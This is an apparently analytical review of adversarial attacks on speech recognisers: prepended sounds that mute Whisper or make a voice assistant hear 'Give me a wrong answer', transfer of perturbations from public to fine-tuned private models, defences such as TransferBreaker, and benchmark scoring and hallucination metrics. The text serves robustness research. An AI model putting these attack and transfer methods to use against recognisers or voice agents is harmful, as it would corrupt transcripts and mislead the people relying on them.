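The usual formula for an attack, x + δ, requires δ to have the same length as the speech. A prepended sound makes the recording longer and leaves the speech unchanged. This attack can still fit the formula if the tester first puts 0.64 seconds of silence before the clean recording. The sound then replaces that silence, and δ is zero throughout the speech.

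A signal-to-noise ratio can be calculated for a sound added before speech, but it is misleading. If ten seconds of speech with a typical amplitude of 3,000 follow a sound at a constant 2% of full scale, or about 655, the ratio is about 25 dB. It would rise if the person kept talking, even though the sound stayed the same. A listener also hears the sound on its own, with no speech to cover it. The sound's length and loudness therefore describe it better than the ratio does.

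A broader definition, a change to the audio that leaves the correct transcript unchanged, includes both prepended sounds and the noise gaps in WildASR, neither of which covers any words. But when an attack inserts a phrase, we need to check that the correct transcript is still the same. If people can hear "Give me a wrong answer" in the sound, the recogniser has transcribed it correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that Zoom's transcription didn't pick up the phrase, but Zoom is another recogniser, and only listeners can settle what people hear. In their listening study, they asked how natural and how unusual the sounds were, not whether people heard the phrase.

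### Speech the attacker hasn't heard

Universal attacks are the more realistic threat to live speech because the attacker does all the computation beforehand. Raina and colleagues make this argument for prepended sounds, which have to play before the speech exists and so can't be tailored to it. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a person asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the sound for "Give me a wrong answer", and the assistant replied that it was Albuquerque.

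A signal that covers the whole utterance is harder to use in a room than a prepended sound. Neekhara and colleagues always started theirs at the first sample of the recording, and their results don't show what happens if it starts half a second late. A prepended sound doesn't need such exact timing, but it has to reach the recogniser near the start of a stretch of speech. In the live trials, the attacker played it as someone began talking or during a pause.

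A universal perturbation has a smaller advantage for uploaded files, because an attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each file, which usually does more harm at the same strength. The universal one mainly saves time for someone with thousands of videos.

These attacks don't require knowing the words in a recording, but Neekhara and colleagues, Raina and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all used the target model's gradients. The muting sound for one Whisper model failed completely on others unless the search had included them. Reuse also helps defenders, because a service that receives the same odd sound at the start of many recordings can learn to recognise it. Liu and colleagues found that adding clicks or claps over their sound noticeably reduced its success.

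## Tests of whether attacks carry over to other models

Both attacks in Speech Robust Bench need the target model's gradients. If a company keeps its recogniser private, an attacker can compute a perturbation on another recogniser, called a surrogate, and play the perturbed audio to the private one. In experiments since 2020, success rates have ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on how closely the two models are related and whether the attacker wants the private model to transcribe a particular sentence or just make errors.

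### One recording or many, one model or many

An attacker can design a perturbation for one utterance or many, and for one model or many. The table gives each combination's name in the March 2024 version of Speech Robust Bench and shows whether the benchmark tests it.

| | One model | Several models |
|---|---|---|
| One utterance | specific (tested) | general (not tested) |
| Many utterances | general (tested) | general (not tested) |

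Shah and colleagues tested only one of the three general combinations and computed every attack separately for each model. The benchmark therefore measures how much damage an attacker who has Whisper's parameters can do to Whisper, but not how a perturbation made for HuBERT affects Whisper.

A laboratory that has attacked nine models could measure transfer with little extra work, because it already has nine sets of altered recordings. Running each set through the other eight models would give 72 measurements without any new searches for attacks.

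The "several models" column covers cases where an attacker includes several known models in one search and cases where the attacker hopes a perturbation works on a model outside the search. The muting sounds of Raina and colleagues silenced other Whisper models only if the search had included those models. The danger for a private recogniser is that a perturbation found using other models also works on it.

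### Gradients that point partly the same way

Let g_A be the gradient of the surrogate's loss on a recording, and g_B the gradient of the target's loss on the same recording. The attacker knows only g_A, so the best small perturbation of length ε is δ = ε × g_A/‖g_A‖. Its effect on the target is

rise in the target's loss ≈ g_B · δ = ε × ‖g_B‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew g_B could raise the loss by ε × ‖g_B‖, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

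A perturbation computed on one model can affect another far more than random noise does, even when the two models' gradients are nearly perpendicular. In a ten-second recording of 160,000 samples, random noise typically has a cosine of 1/400, or 0.0025, with any given direction. If the two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees, the transferred perturbation changes the target's loss about 20 times as much as random noise of equal size typically does. The noise would need to be 26 dB stronger to have the same effect, and the transferred perturbation would need to be 26 dB stronger to match a white-box attack.

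The argument also holds when the attacker limits the largest change to any one sample. The attack then moves each sample up or down by the full amount allowed, according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. If all the target's gradient entries are equally large, the effect depends on how often the two models' gradients have the same sign. Matching signs on 84,000 samples and opposite signs on 76,000 give 5% of the white-box effect. With random signs, the number of matches would typically be within about 200 of 80,000.

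*TransferBreaker* uses the same first-order approximation to explain transfer. The approximation can't predict a word error rate, because the loss can rise without changing any words. It also applies near the starting point, but a long search moves away from there and may adapt the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate model.

### Whole sentences between separately trained models

In *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), Hadi Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines a network's starting values. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and computed attacks to make individual copies transcribe them as phrases such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 attack recordings made another copy produce the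 chosen phrase, even among its ten most probable transcripts. A second experiment used projected gradient descent to produce 239,968 attack recordings, and none of them transferred.

Using the same seed made no difference. Training on graphics processors introduces small random variations, so two runs with identical settings still produce different networks.

The totals somewhat exaggerate the amount of evidence, because the first experiment has only 1,078 possible combinations of its 98 recordings and 11 phrases, and many of the attack recordings are versions of one attack at different strengths. Still, the lack of any successes is strong evidence that this kind of transfer is rare between such models.

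Attacks with easier targets did transfer. When the target was the transcript that the surrogate already ranked second most likely, 6.5% of the quieter attacks and 40% of the louder ones worked on another copy. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the second model's transcript exactly matched the chosen text. An attack that turned the transcript into nonsense counted as a failure, so the zero success rates don't show that the other copies transcribed the recordings correctly.

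The same survey discusses an earlier attack, hidden in music, that transferred from the Kaldi recogniser to the commercial service iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same pretrained Kaldi model and suggested that attacks might transfer between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned versions. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) also reports that gradient-based audio attacks can transfer, contrary to an earlier finding.

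In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recogniser at a time to find out what prevents transfer. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they switched to a tiny model, with about 250,000 parameters, that recognises the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies of each version and measured how often an attack on one copy made another copy output the attacker's chosen label.

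| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Learned sound features instead of hand-designed ones | 60 |
| A convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88 |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99 |
| A larger vocabulary | 19 |
| Longer sequences of words | 4 |

A recurrent layer carries information forward from one moment to the next, while a convolutional layer processes a short stretch of sound at a time. The results also show that attacks transfer much less easily when the output is long. To produce a chosen sentence, the second model has to assign the right letters throughout the recording, and a few wrong letters can ruin the sentence.

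A recogniser of nine digits is much simpler than a commercial product, so the experiment's percentages don't carry over. But newer designs such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 lack some of the obstacles to transfer that it identified. They learn their features from raw audio samples and have no recurrent layers, although they still output long sequences.

### Models with similar pretraining

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that targeted attacks transfer between models that begin with self-supervised pretraining, such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. In this pretraining, a network learns from audio without transcripts, usually by predicting hidden parts of it. Developers then train the network to transcribe.

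In one test, researchers gave each of 85 LibriSpeech utterances an unrelated target sentence of similar length. They computed each perturbation on a wav2vec 2.0 model and a HuBERT model together, and used a third model to choose the version most likely to transfer. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 30 dB. They then ran the perturbed recordings through 12 other models.

| Models outside the search | Self-supervised pretraining | Match with the attacker's sentence (%) | WER against the correct transcript (%) |
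|---|---|---|---|
| Six | audiobooks similar to the surrogates' | 50–81 | 100 |
| Two | other or additional audio | 20–22 | 100 |
| Four | none | 6–8 | 63–91 |

The match is 100% minus the WER measured against the attacker's sentence. A score of 81% therefore means that most of the words matched that sentence, not that 81% of recordings produced it exactly. Olivier and colleagues capped the WER in the last column at 100%.

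The four models without self-supervised pretraining produced almost none of the attacker's words, but they still got most of the speaker's words wrong. The WER of a SpeechBrain transformer rose from 2.3% to 90.6%. Olivier and colleagues describe these four models as partially resisting the untargeted attack, which overstates the transformer's resistance.

Shared training data may explain some of this harm, because three of the four models learned to transcribe from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech as the surrogates. But the fourth, M-CTC, learned from Common Voice, and its WER still rose from 21.7% to 76.4%. The experiment did not test random noise at 30 dB for comparison, but ordinary noise that weak had almost no effect in the tests described earlier.

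Olivier and colleagues tested whether pretraining causes attacks to carry over by training two wav2vec 2.0 models without it. They measured an attack's success by the percentage of matching characters. Two unrelated sentences match by about 15% to 20%, so lower scores mean that the attack failed. Attacks from fully trained wav2vec 2.0 models scored 25% to 47% on models that were pretrained separately and 7% to 11% on the two models without pretraining.

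The models without pretraining were less accurate, with WERs of 9.1% and 11.3% on clean speech. This could have confounded the comparison, but poor accuracy alone doesn't prevent transfer. A pretrained model that had learned to transcribe from only ten hours of speech had a similar WER, 11.1%, and attacks from separately pretrained models scored about 43% on it.

Attacks computed on the large HuBERT model scored 72% on a large wav2vec 2.0 model, but attacks computed on the wav2vec 2.0 model scored only 49% on HuBERT. Each attack scored 97% on the model it was computed on. The cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so the gradient argument can't explain the difference. The two searches took different paths, and the search on HuBERT ended at perturbations that transferred better.

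Olivier and colleagues attribute the effect of pretraining to the cues that models learn. Speech is so redundant that people can follow it even after a filter has removed most of its frequencies. Two recognisers that learn only to transcribe can therefore rely on different cues. A model pretrained to predict hidden audio has to learn many more cues, so two such models probably share more of them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the overlap directly.

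If they are right, a demanding target should need more shared cues than a simple one. Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformer recognisers and tried only to add the word "But" at the beginning of the transcript. This attack transferred in 18% of cases on average. Whole-phrase attacks on DeepSpeech never transferred, but the two results come from different models as well as different targets. In their better-controlled test on images, attacks that specified only a classifier's top answer transferred more than 30% of the time. As the attacks specified more of the ranking, transfer fell close to the 10% expected by chance, while white-box success stayed above 95%.

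*TransAudio* (2023) also uses smaller targets, deleting, inserting or substituting words instead of replacing the whole transcript.

### Fine-tuned versions of public models

Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can then download only the public model. *TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, tests how well this secrecy protects against attacks.

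The researchers fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of speech for each language. They computed untargeted attacks on the public models, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, and ran the attacked recordings through the fine-tuned versions, which stand in for private models. The attacker never queries the private model. The table gives average WERs in per cent over the 12 combinations of model and language.

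| Model | Clean speech | Attack computed on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.5 | 136.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Fine-tuned with standard adversarial training | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned with TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

The attack raised WER by about 112 points for the public models and 76 points for the ordinary fine-tuned versions, so about two thirds of the added errors remained after fine-tuning.

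In Polish, the attack added 74 to 77 points to the WER of three fine-tuned models, while babble with about four times the amplitude added only 3 to 10, so loudness doesn't explain the damage. The signal-to-noise ratio was 27 dB for the attack and 15 dB for the babble.

More training data gave little protection. In a separate test on Polish parliamentary speech, the researchers fine-tuned two models on up to 1,000 hours. Increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%. They call the vulnerability fundamental, but every model in this test started from the public model's parameters, so the result doesn't show how a model trained from a different starting point would do.

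Standard adversarial training tries to make the target model less sensitive to perturbations in every direction. The *TransferBreaker* defence concentrates on directions that already work against the public model, by adding attacks computed on that model to the training data. It also adds attacks computed from both models' gradients, and penalises the target if its internal representation of attacked speech moves away from the public model's representation of clean speech.

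Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the defence raises WER on clean speech by 2.5 points and makes each pass through the training data take about twelve times as long. The gain also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows how the defence works can use the same method to train a surrogate, then attack the surrogate instead of the public model. The next table gives the WER of four defended models as the attacker's knowledge increases.

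| Model used to compute the attack | Whisper medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| A defended surrogate trained on other data | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| A defended surrogate trained on the same data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The defended model itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

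The average of 27.8% therefore applies only to an attacker who uses the original public model. Training a surrogate on other public recordings roughly doubled Whisper's WER under attack. Even attacks made with the surrogate trained on the same data were 8 to 9 points less effective than white-box attacks, because random variation in training made the two models slightly different.

In the 2020 experiments, similar random differences blocked every attack aimed at a preset phrase such as "open the door". The attacks here only had to cause errors, and all the models began as copies of one public model. Either difference could explain why these attacks transferred much better.

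### Perturbing what recognisers have in common

If transfer depends on what two models share, attacks that disrupt shared representations of sound might transfer better than attacks on one model's transcript. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* on three recognisers not used to create the attacks. They counted an attack as successful if it made more than half the characters wrong. Success rates ranged from 5% to 38.5% without their method and from 27.5% to 64.5% with it.

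These perturbations were much louder than those in *TransferBreaker*. Their signal-to-noise ratios were about 8 to 15 dB, which means the added signal had 18% to 40% of the speech's amplitude. The results are good evidence that shared representations help an attack transfer, but not that a perturbation as quiet as the attacks at 27 or 30 dB can transfer.

A 2026 attack by Liao and colleagues changes a description of the speech sounds and then regenerates the audio. It harmed adversarially trained versions of Whisper almost as much as the original, which suggests that some defences against ordinary attacks don't protect against changes to such descriptions. Regenerating the audio may also alter what people hear, so this result needs a listening test.

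By contrast, *TransferBreaker* found that attacks designed for better transfer gained little against models trained to keep their representations stable. It tested four such attacks on six defended models, and none raised the WER by more than 3.2 points over the usual attack. One, from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024), concentrated the perturbation on stretches of speech. Another increased the disturbance inside an intermediate layer and did slightly worse than the usual attack on five of the six models. Its advantage may depend on targeting a representation that the defender hasn't already protected.

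### When a specific attack works elsewhere

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't generally expect specific perturbations to be very effective on other models or utterances. That expectation is correct for some other models but not all.

| Relationship between surrogate and target | A chosen sentence unrelated to the original | Any errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of DeepSpeech trained separately | 0% of attacks succeed | – |
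| Self-supervised models pretrained on similar audio | 50–81% match | WER of 100% |
| Self-supervised models pretrained on other audio | 20–22% match | WER of 100% |
| Self-supervised surrogates, target without such pretraining | 6–8% match | WER of 63–91% |
| Public model and its fine-tuned versions | – | average WER of 92.6% |

A dash means that the experiment didn't measure that outcome. The expectation that attacks don't carry over holds for unrelated sentences when the models were trained separately and don't share self-supervised pretraining. It fails for unrelated sentences between similarly pretrained models, and for general errors in every measured pair in the table. Both attacks in Speech Robust Bench are untargeted, so the expectation is least reliable for the kind of attack it uses.

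The table doesn't cover every important pair of source and target models. The fine-tuning results come from attacks within one model's family, so they don't show whether a perturbation made for Whisper would harm a private model based on wav2vec 2.0. The attacks by Olivier and colleagues carried over between model designs, but most of the target models were trained on LibriSpeech, which also supplied the test recordings.

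These experiments also don't test whether a perturbation transfers between utterances, because they play the same altered utterance to each model. To test this, a laboratory could add the perturbation computed for one recording to another recording at the same strength. Some perturbations, called universal attacks, work on many recordings, but their designers searched for that property. A perturbation computed for a single recording might work much less well on others.

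### Choosing a recogniser with private parameters

The transfer results are another reason to doubt the 2024 suggestion by Shah and colleagues that a self-trained wav2vec 2.0 model may be a better choice than Whisper against black-box attackers. The wav2vec 2.0 model was pretrained with self-supervision on 60,000 hours of audio, like the surrogates Olivier and colleagues used, and attacks from those surrogates raised the WER of other self-supervised models to 100%. Whisper might be no safer, because *TransferBreaker* found that attacks transfer strongly from public Whisper models to their fine-tuned versions.

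A buyer should therefore ask which public model a private recogniser started from. If it is an ordinary fine-tuned version of a popular model, keeping the new parameters secret gives little protection against attacks that cause errors. A separately trained recogniser is a better choice for a buyer worried about attackers inserting exact commands, but attacks may still garble its transcripts, which could be enough to get an abusive video past a filter.

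The buyer could also measure transfer directly by computing attacks on several plausible surrogates and running the altered recordings through each candidate. The surrogates should include the public model most closely related to the candidate. Testing with random noise of the same strength would show how much of the damage comes from added sound alone.

Suppose one candidate model has a WER of 90% under white-box attack but at most 25% under transferred attacks, while another has 60% and 55%. The first is safer if its parameters and closely related models stay private, and the second is safer if attackers can download the model. A low WER under transferred attacks applies only to the surrogates tested, so the release of a public model similar to the private one would be a reason to repeat the test.

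A recogniser that resists every transferred perturbation could still fail against other black-box attacks. *The Faults in our ASRs* describes signal-processing attacks that exploit the early stages of recognition and need no surrogate model. They took a few seconds and at most 15 queries.

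## Severity, scores and whether the kinds of test agree

A benchmark with many perturbations at several severity levels produces too many error rates to compare one by one. To combine them, its designers have to decide how many extra errors in heavy noise are as bad as one extra error in light noise. Shah and colleagues made this decision differently in 2024 and 2025, and the choice affects which models look robust.

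### Dividing by an older recogniser's errors

The 2024 version of Speech Robust Bench used a normalised word error rate (NWER). For each perturbation at each severity level,

NWER = WER of the tested model / WER of DeepSpeech on the same altered recordings

This stops the hardest tests from dominating the average, just as dividing by AlexNet's errors does in the ImageNet benchmark.

The weakness of this method is that its measure of difficulty depends on what DeepSpeech happens to be bad at. DeepSpeech was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, and in the later results its WER was 93.4 points higher on accented volunteers than on clean audiobooks. HuBERT large's WER rose by 14.1 points on the same accents, 15% of DeepSpeech's increase. In environmental noise, its increase was about 34% of DeepSpeech's. Dividing by DeepSpeech's errors would therefore make accents look like less of a problem for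 HuBERT than noise, mainly because DeepSpeech is so bad at accents. Shah and colleagues recommend a baseline with sensible results, for instance one that doesn't make fewer errors as severity rises, but such a baseline can still be unusually bad at some kinds of test.

Changing the test method can reverse a ranking of models. In 2024, a wav2vec 2.0 model for Spanish ranked as more robust than the large Whisper model. In the later results, Whisper's average score on Spanish audiobooks is 6.7 and the wav2vec 2.0 model's is 20.6, where lower is better. Both the perturbations and the scoring method had changed, so either could explain the reversal.

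The 2024 version also scored stability, using the variance of a test set's WER over repeated random draws of noise. The ImageNet benchmark instead counts how often a classifier's label changes, which doesn't work for whole sentences. If four draws give WERs of 8%, 10%, 10% and 12%, the variance is 2 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Low variance alone doesn't show that a recogniser is good, because one that always returned an empty transcript would have a WER of 100% on every draw and a variance of zero.

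### Dividing by predicted sound quality

The 2025 version replaced DeepSpeech with programs that estimate how bad the altered audio sounds. Normalised WER degradation is

NWERD = 100 × WERD / predicted loss of quality in per cent

On accented Spanish, for example, the division more than tripled Canary's already extreme score, from a WERD of 205 points to an NWERD of 700, so the divisor must have been about 29%.

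The estimates come from two programs. DNSMOS predicts listeners' ratings from the altered audio alone. Shah and colleagues also used it to select clean accented recordings. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), an older measure from the telephone industry, compares the altered recording with the original. The recorded accents have no matching original, so the benchmark has only DNSMOS scores for them.

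PESQ works poorly for some of these perturbations. It rates changes of pitch and speed as almost equally damaging at every severity level, although a pitch shift of a quarter of an octave is much easier to ignore than one of a whole octave. This is probably because any such change stops the two recordings from matching, and PESQ treats the mismatch as damage. The division then no longer gives more weight to errors on easy audio. Suppose a model loses 5 points at the mildest level and 40 at the hardest. With a divisor of 80% for both, the scores are about 6 and 50. With a more plausible divisor of 20% for the mildest level, its score would be 25.

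PESQ and DNSMOS differ widely on synthesised speech, with PESQ measuring a quality loss of 83.4% and DNSMOS a loss of 15.7%. PESQ compares the synthesised sentence with the original recording, and their timing differs because the synthesised sentence is a new reading. DNSMOS scores only the synthesised voice, which is fairly clean. The table shows how this difference affects the score of a recogniser that makes eight extra errors per hundred words.

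| Divisor | Loss of quality (%) | NWERD |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ alone | 83.4 | 9.6 |
| Mean of the two | 49.6 | 16.1 |
| DNSMOS alone | 15.7 | 51.0 |

The transcripts are the same in all three rows. Sound quality is also different from intelligibility. Steady hiss can be unpleasant even when every word is clear, and a muffled recording can sound pleasant but be hard to follow.

Shah and colleagues leave the attack results as plain WERD. Dividing them would produce enormous scores, because an attack at 40 dB hardly affects sound quality and the divisor would be close to zero. Each model also receives different attack audio, so each would need its own divisor. But without a common scale, a buyer can't tell whether a score of 44 under attack is a bigger weakness than a score of 7 for audio processing, and an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

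### Whether the tests rank models alike

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, since they need only the order of the models within each kind of test. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orders. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

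Shah and colleagues report the scores needed to calculate these correlations, but not the correlations themselves. The first column below uses their main table of nine English models. The second uses the fourteen models with a complete set of scores on English audiobooks, and the third uses the same models without SpeechT5, which came last on every score.

| Rankings compared | Nine models | Fourteen models, audiobooks | Without SpeechT5 |
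|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial average and specific attacks | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Non-adversarial average and universal attacks | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Specific attacks and universal attacks | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In the audiobook results, recognisers that are more robust to noise also tend to be more robust to specific attacks. The results for the nine models alone suggest the opposite, but much of the difference comes from the TED talks, where specific attacks did far more harm to Whisper than to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Whisper is the most robust family on ordinary perturbations, so including the talks lowers the correlation.

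Nine models are also very few. Two unrelated rankings of nine would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.5 about a fifth of the time. The fourteen models are less independent than they look, since five are versions of Whisper and four are versions of wav2vec 2.0. These figures can't settle whether the true relationship is positive or negative. They do rule out close agreement among these models, and individual results show how large the disagreements can be:

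| Model | Rank, non-adversarial | Rank, specific attacks | Rank, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Canary | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Whisper base | 11 | 13 | 2 |

These are ranks among the fourteen models tested on audiobooks. Whisper base copes badly with ordinary perturbations but does better against universal attacks than expected from those results. Canary's good score in noise did not predict how it would do under attack, so the attack tests were still needed.

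Accuracy on clean or lightly varied speech is no substitute for a robustness test. Canary ranked first on a public leaderboard of recognisers but fifth for robustness in the tests by Shah and colleagues, largely because it had trouble with changes of speed and pitch.

### Size, training data and design

In 2024, Shah and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to be more robust and that the amount of training data matters much less. For adversarial attacks, the link between size and robustness was weaker and less consistent. The best evidence comes from comparing models within one family, because they differ in fewer ways besides size. The table gives average NWERD on audiobooks in the later version.

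| Family | Parameters (millions) | Average NWERD |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 39 / 74 / 244 / 769 / 1,550 | 26.2 / 19.8 / 9.2 / 6.0 / 3.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours | 95 / 317 | 23.8 / 18.9 |
| Parakeet with CTC | 600 / 1,100 | 6.7 / 5.4 |
| Parakeet with a transducer | 600 / 1,100 | 6.1 / 4.0 |
| HuBERT | 317 / 964 | 10.6 / 13.2 |

Larger models do better in every family except HuBERT, where the larger model was also worse on TED talks. Both HuBERT models were trained on 60,000 hours of audio, so the amount of data doesn't explain the exception.

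The claim about training data is weaker. It rests on plotting all the models together, and the ones with more data also differ in size and design. Two wav2vec 2.0 models with 317 million parameters make a better comparison. The one trained on 960 hours of audio had an average NWERD of 18.9, and the one trained on 63,000 hours of more varied audio had 13.6. Moving from the base model to the large one gave an equally large improvement. The extra data didn't help against attacks on audiobooks, where specific attacks added 61.0 points for the model with more data and 44.3 for the other, and universal attacks also did more harm to the model with more data. On the talks, specific attacks did equal harm to both. Data also can't make up for a very small network, since Whisper tiny was trained on 680,000 hours and still did far worse than HuBERT large.

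Nvidia released Parakeet in CTC and transducer versions at two sizes, which allows a rough comparison of the two designs. Which design did better depended on the recordings. The transducers did better on perturbed audiobooks, but the CTC versions lost fewer points at both sizes in real meetings and at dinner parties. With microphones across the room, the gap between the larger models was 4.3 points in meetings and 2.5 at dinner parties.

 

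### Across languages and conditions

Tay and colleagues found that robustness in one language or condition often fails to carry over to another, as in their test of distant microphones. The table shows how many percentage points microphone distance added to the error rate on sentences read aloud. The figures are word error rates for English and character error rates for the other languages.

| System | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean |
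|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 3.1 | 29.3 | 44.3 |
| Nova 2 | 15.5 | 65.0 | 12.5 | 39.4 |
| Whisper large v3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Of the seven systems in the benchmark, Qwen2-Audio degraded the least in Chinese and the most in Japanese and Korean. Whisper and Gemini 3 Pro were steady across all four languages, so robustness in one language does carry over to others for some systems.

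System rankings can differ just as much between conditions within one language. Of the seven systems tested on English read speech, Scribe V1 was the least affected by distance and the most affected by noise gaps. The rank correlation between those two tests is 0.04. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer couldn't have used the ranking on one test to predict the ranking on the other.

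Tay and colleagues also use the WER at the 90th percentile of utterances to set a severity limit for a particular product. A standard algorithm finds the "elbow", the level of distortion at which this WER starts to climb faster. A voice assistant could ask the user to repeat a command when distortion passes that level. But the error rate can be unacceptable even below the elbow, which only marks a change in the curve's slope. If the 90th-percentile WER is already 40% before the elbow, the product needs a stricter limit.

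### Invented text

WER gives a misheard word the same weight as a hallucinated one, meaning a word with no basis in the audio. If someone says "delete" and the recogniser writes "delete all", WER counts one insertion, but a voice agent acting on that transcript could destroy the user's files.

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) measured hallucinations with a hallucination error rate (HER), the share of utterances whose transcript contains a hallucination. They gave GPT-4o mini the correct transcript and the recogniser's output and asked it to classify the mistake.

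| Recordings | Model | WER (%) | HER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | wav2vec 2.0 large | 43.4 | 6.2 |
| Conversations | Qwen2-Audio | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| US Supreme Court | Whisper large v3 | 18.8 | 15.4 |
| Speech at home | Whisper large v3 | 32.4 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial audio | Whisper large v3 | 33.3 | 49.8 |

On the conversations, the two models had similar WERs, but Qwen2-Audio invented text about five times as often. Whisper's WER was nearly the same on speech at home and on adversarial audio, but it invented three times as much on the adversarial audio. Two ordinary digital effects, pitch shifting and time stretching, also raised both WER and HER by roughly 242% for Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, compared with about 142% for white noise.

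The classifier agreed with a human annotator on 60% of a sample of very inaccurate transcripts, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. It also has no access to the audio. It labelled all of HuBERT's transcripts of the adversarial recordings as hallucinations, although HuBERT's CTC output is more likely to be a garbled spelling of sounds than fluent invented text. Large gaps, like the one between wav2vec 2.0 and Qwen2-Audio, are therefore more trustworthy than differences of a few points.

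WER can make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. On very short Japanese utterances, Tay and colleagues measured a character error rate of 154.1% for Whisper large v3 but an HER of only 9.4%. This could happen if a few transcripts contained long runs of inserted text. For Nova 2 on Chinese mixed with English, the error rate was 33.7% but the HER was 68.4%.

Papers also define HER differently. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) divides the number of invented tokens by the number of tokens in the correct transcript. If every sentence has 20 words and every transcript contains one invented word, HER is 100% by the first definition and about 5% by the second.

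Human annotation does not depend on a language model. In *HALAS* (2026), annotators found hallucinations in 21.4% to 43.8% of utterances from a set of difficult recordings, depending on the recogniser. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave hallucinations lower scores on average, but the scores overlapped too much with those of other transcripts to separate the two reliably.

WER is undefined for a recording with no speech, because the correct transcript has no words to divide by. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Speech Robust Bench has no separate score for invented text. Shah and colleagues also removed meeting and dinner-party recordings with fewer than three words, because these are often fillers. Very short utterances are among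 the hardest in WildASR, with English WERs of 38.7% to 73.9%, so removing short recordings probably hides some of the worst failures.

### Models fitted to the test recordings

A recogniser's low error rate on a public test set may partly reflect familiarity with that set. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open recognisers for this effect, mainly on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, they often omit an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". A recogniser that transcribes the audio accurately should therefore be marked wrong in these places.

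The researchers found 1,113 such mistakes by looking for places where four of the 11 recognisers disagreed with the reference in the same way. Human annotators had also marked 93% of them. To score each of those four, they used the places that the other three had flagged. The six recognisers with the lowest WERs (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes. The other five reproduced at most 10%, and Whisper large v3 reproduced only 2%.

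In a second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a spoken number and checked whether the model still wrote it. The top models recovered about 40% of the silenced numbers on LibriSpeech. Guessing from context explains some of this. But for several models, the audio raised the probability of the right number more when the voice was that of a speaker in the test set than when a generic voice read the same sentence. Appending eight seconds of unrelated conversation to a VoxPopuli recording also made five of the six high-scoring models reproduce far fewer of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. These models could evidently transcribe the words correctly, but something in the sound of the benchmark recordings changed what they wrote.

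This matters for any test that perturbs a public corpus, and Lebryk and colleagues name Speech Robust Bench among the benchmarks at risk. With noise at 10 dB, Canary-Qwen's rate of reproducing transcript mistakes fell from 22% to 3%, while Cohere's recogniser stayed at 29%. The mistakes affect about 3% of the words in VoxPopuli, so reproducing 22% of them lowers WER by roughly 0.7 points. When noise removes most of that advantage, WERD rises by about 0.6 points even if the model recognises every word as well as before. Cohere's model has the advantage with and without noise, so it cancels out of WERD but still makes the WER too low.

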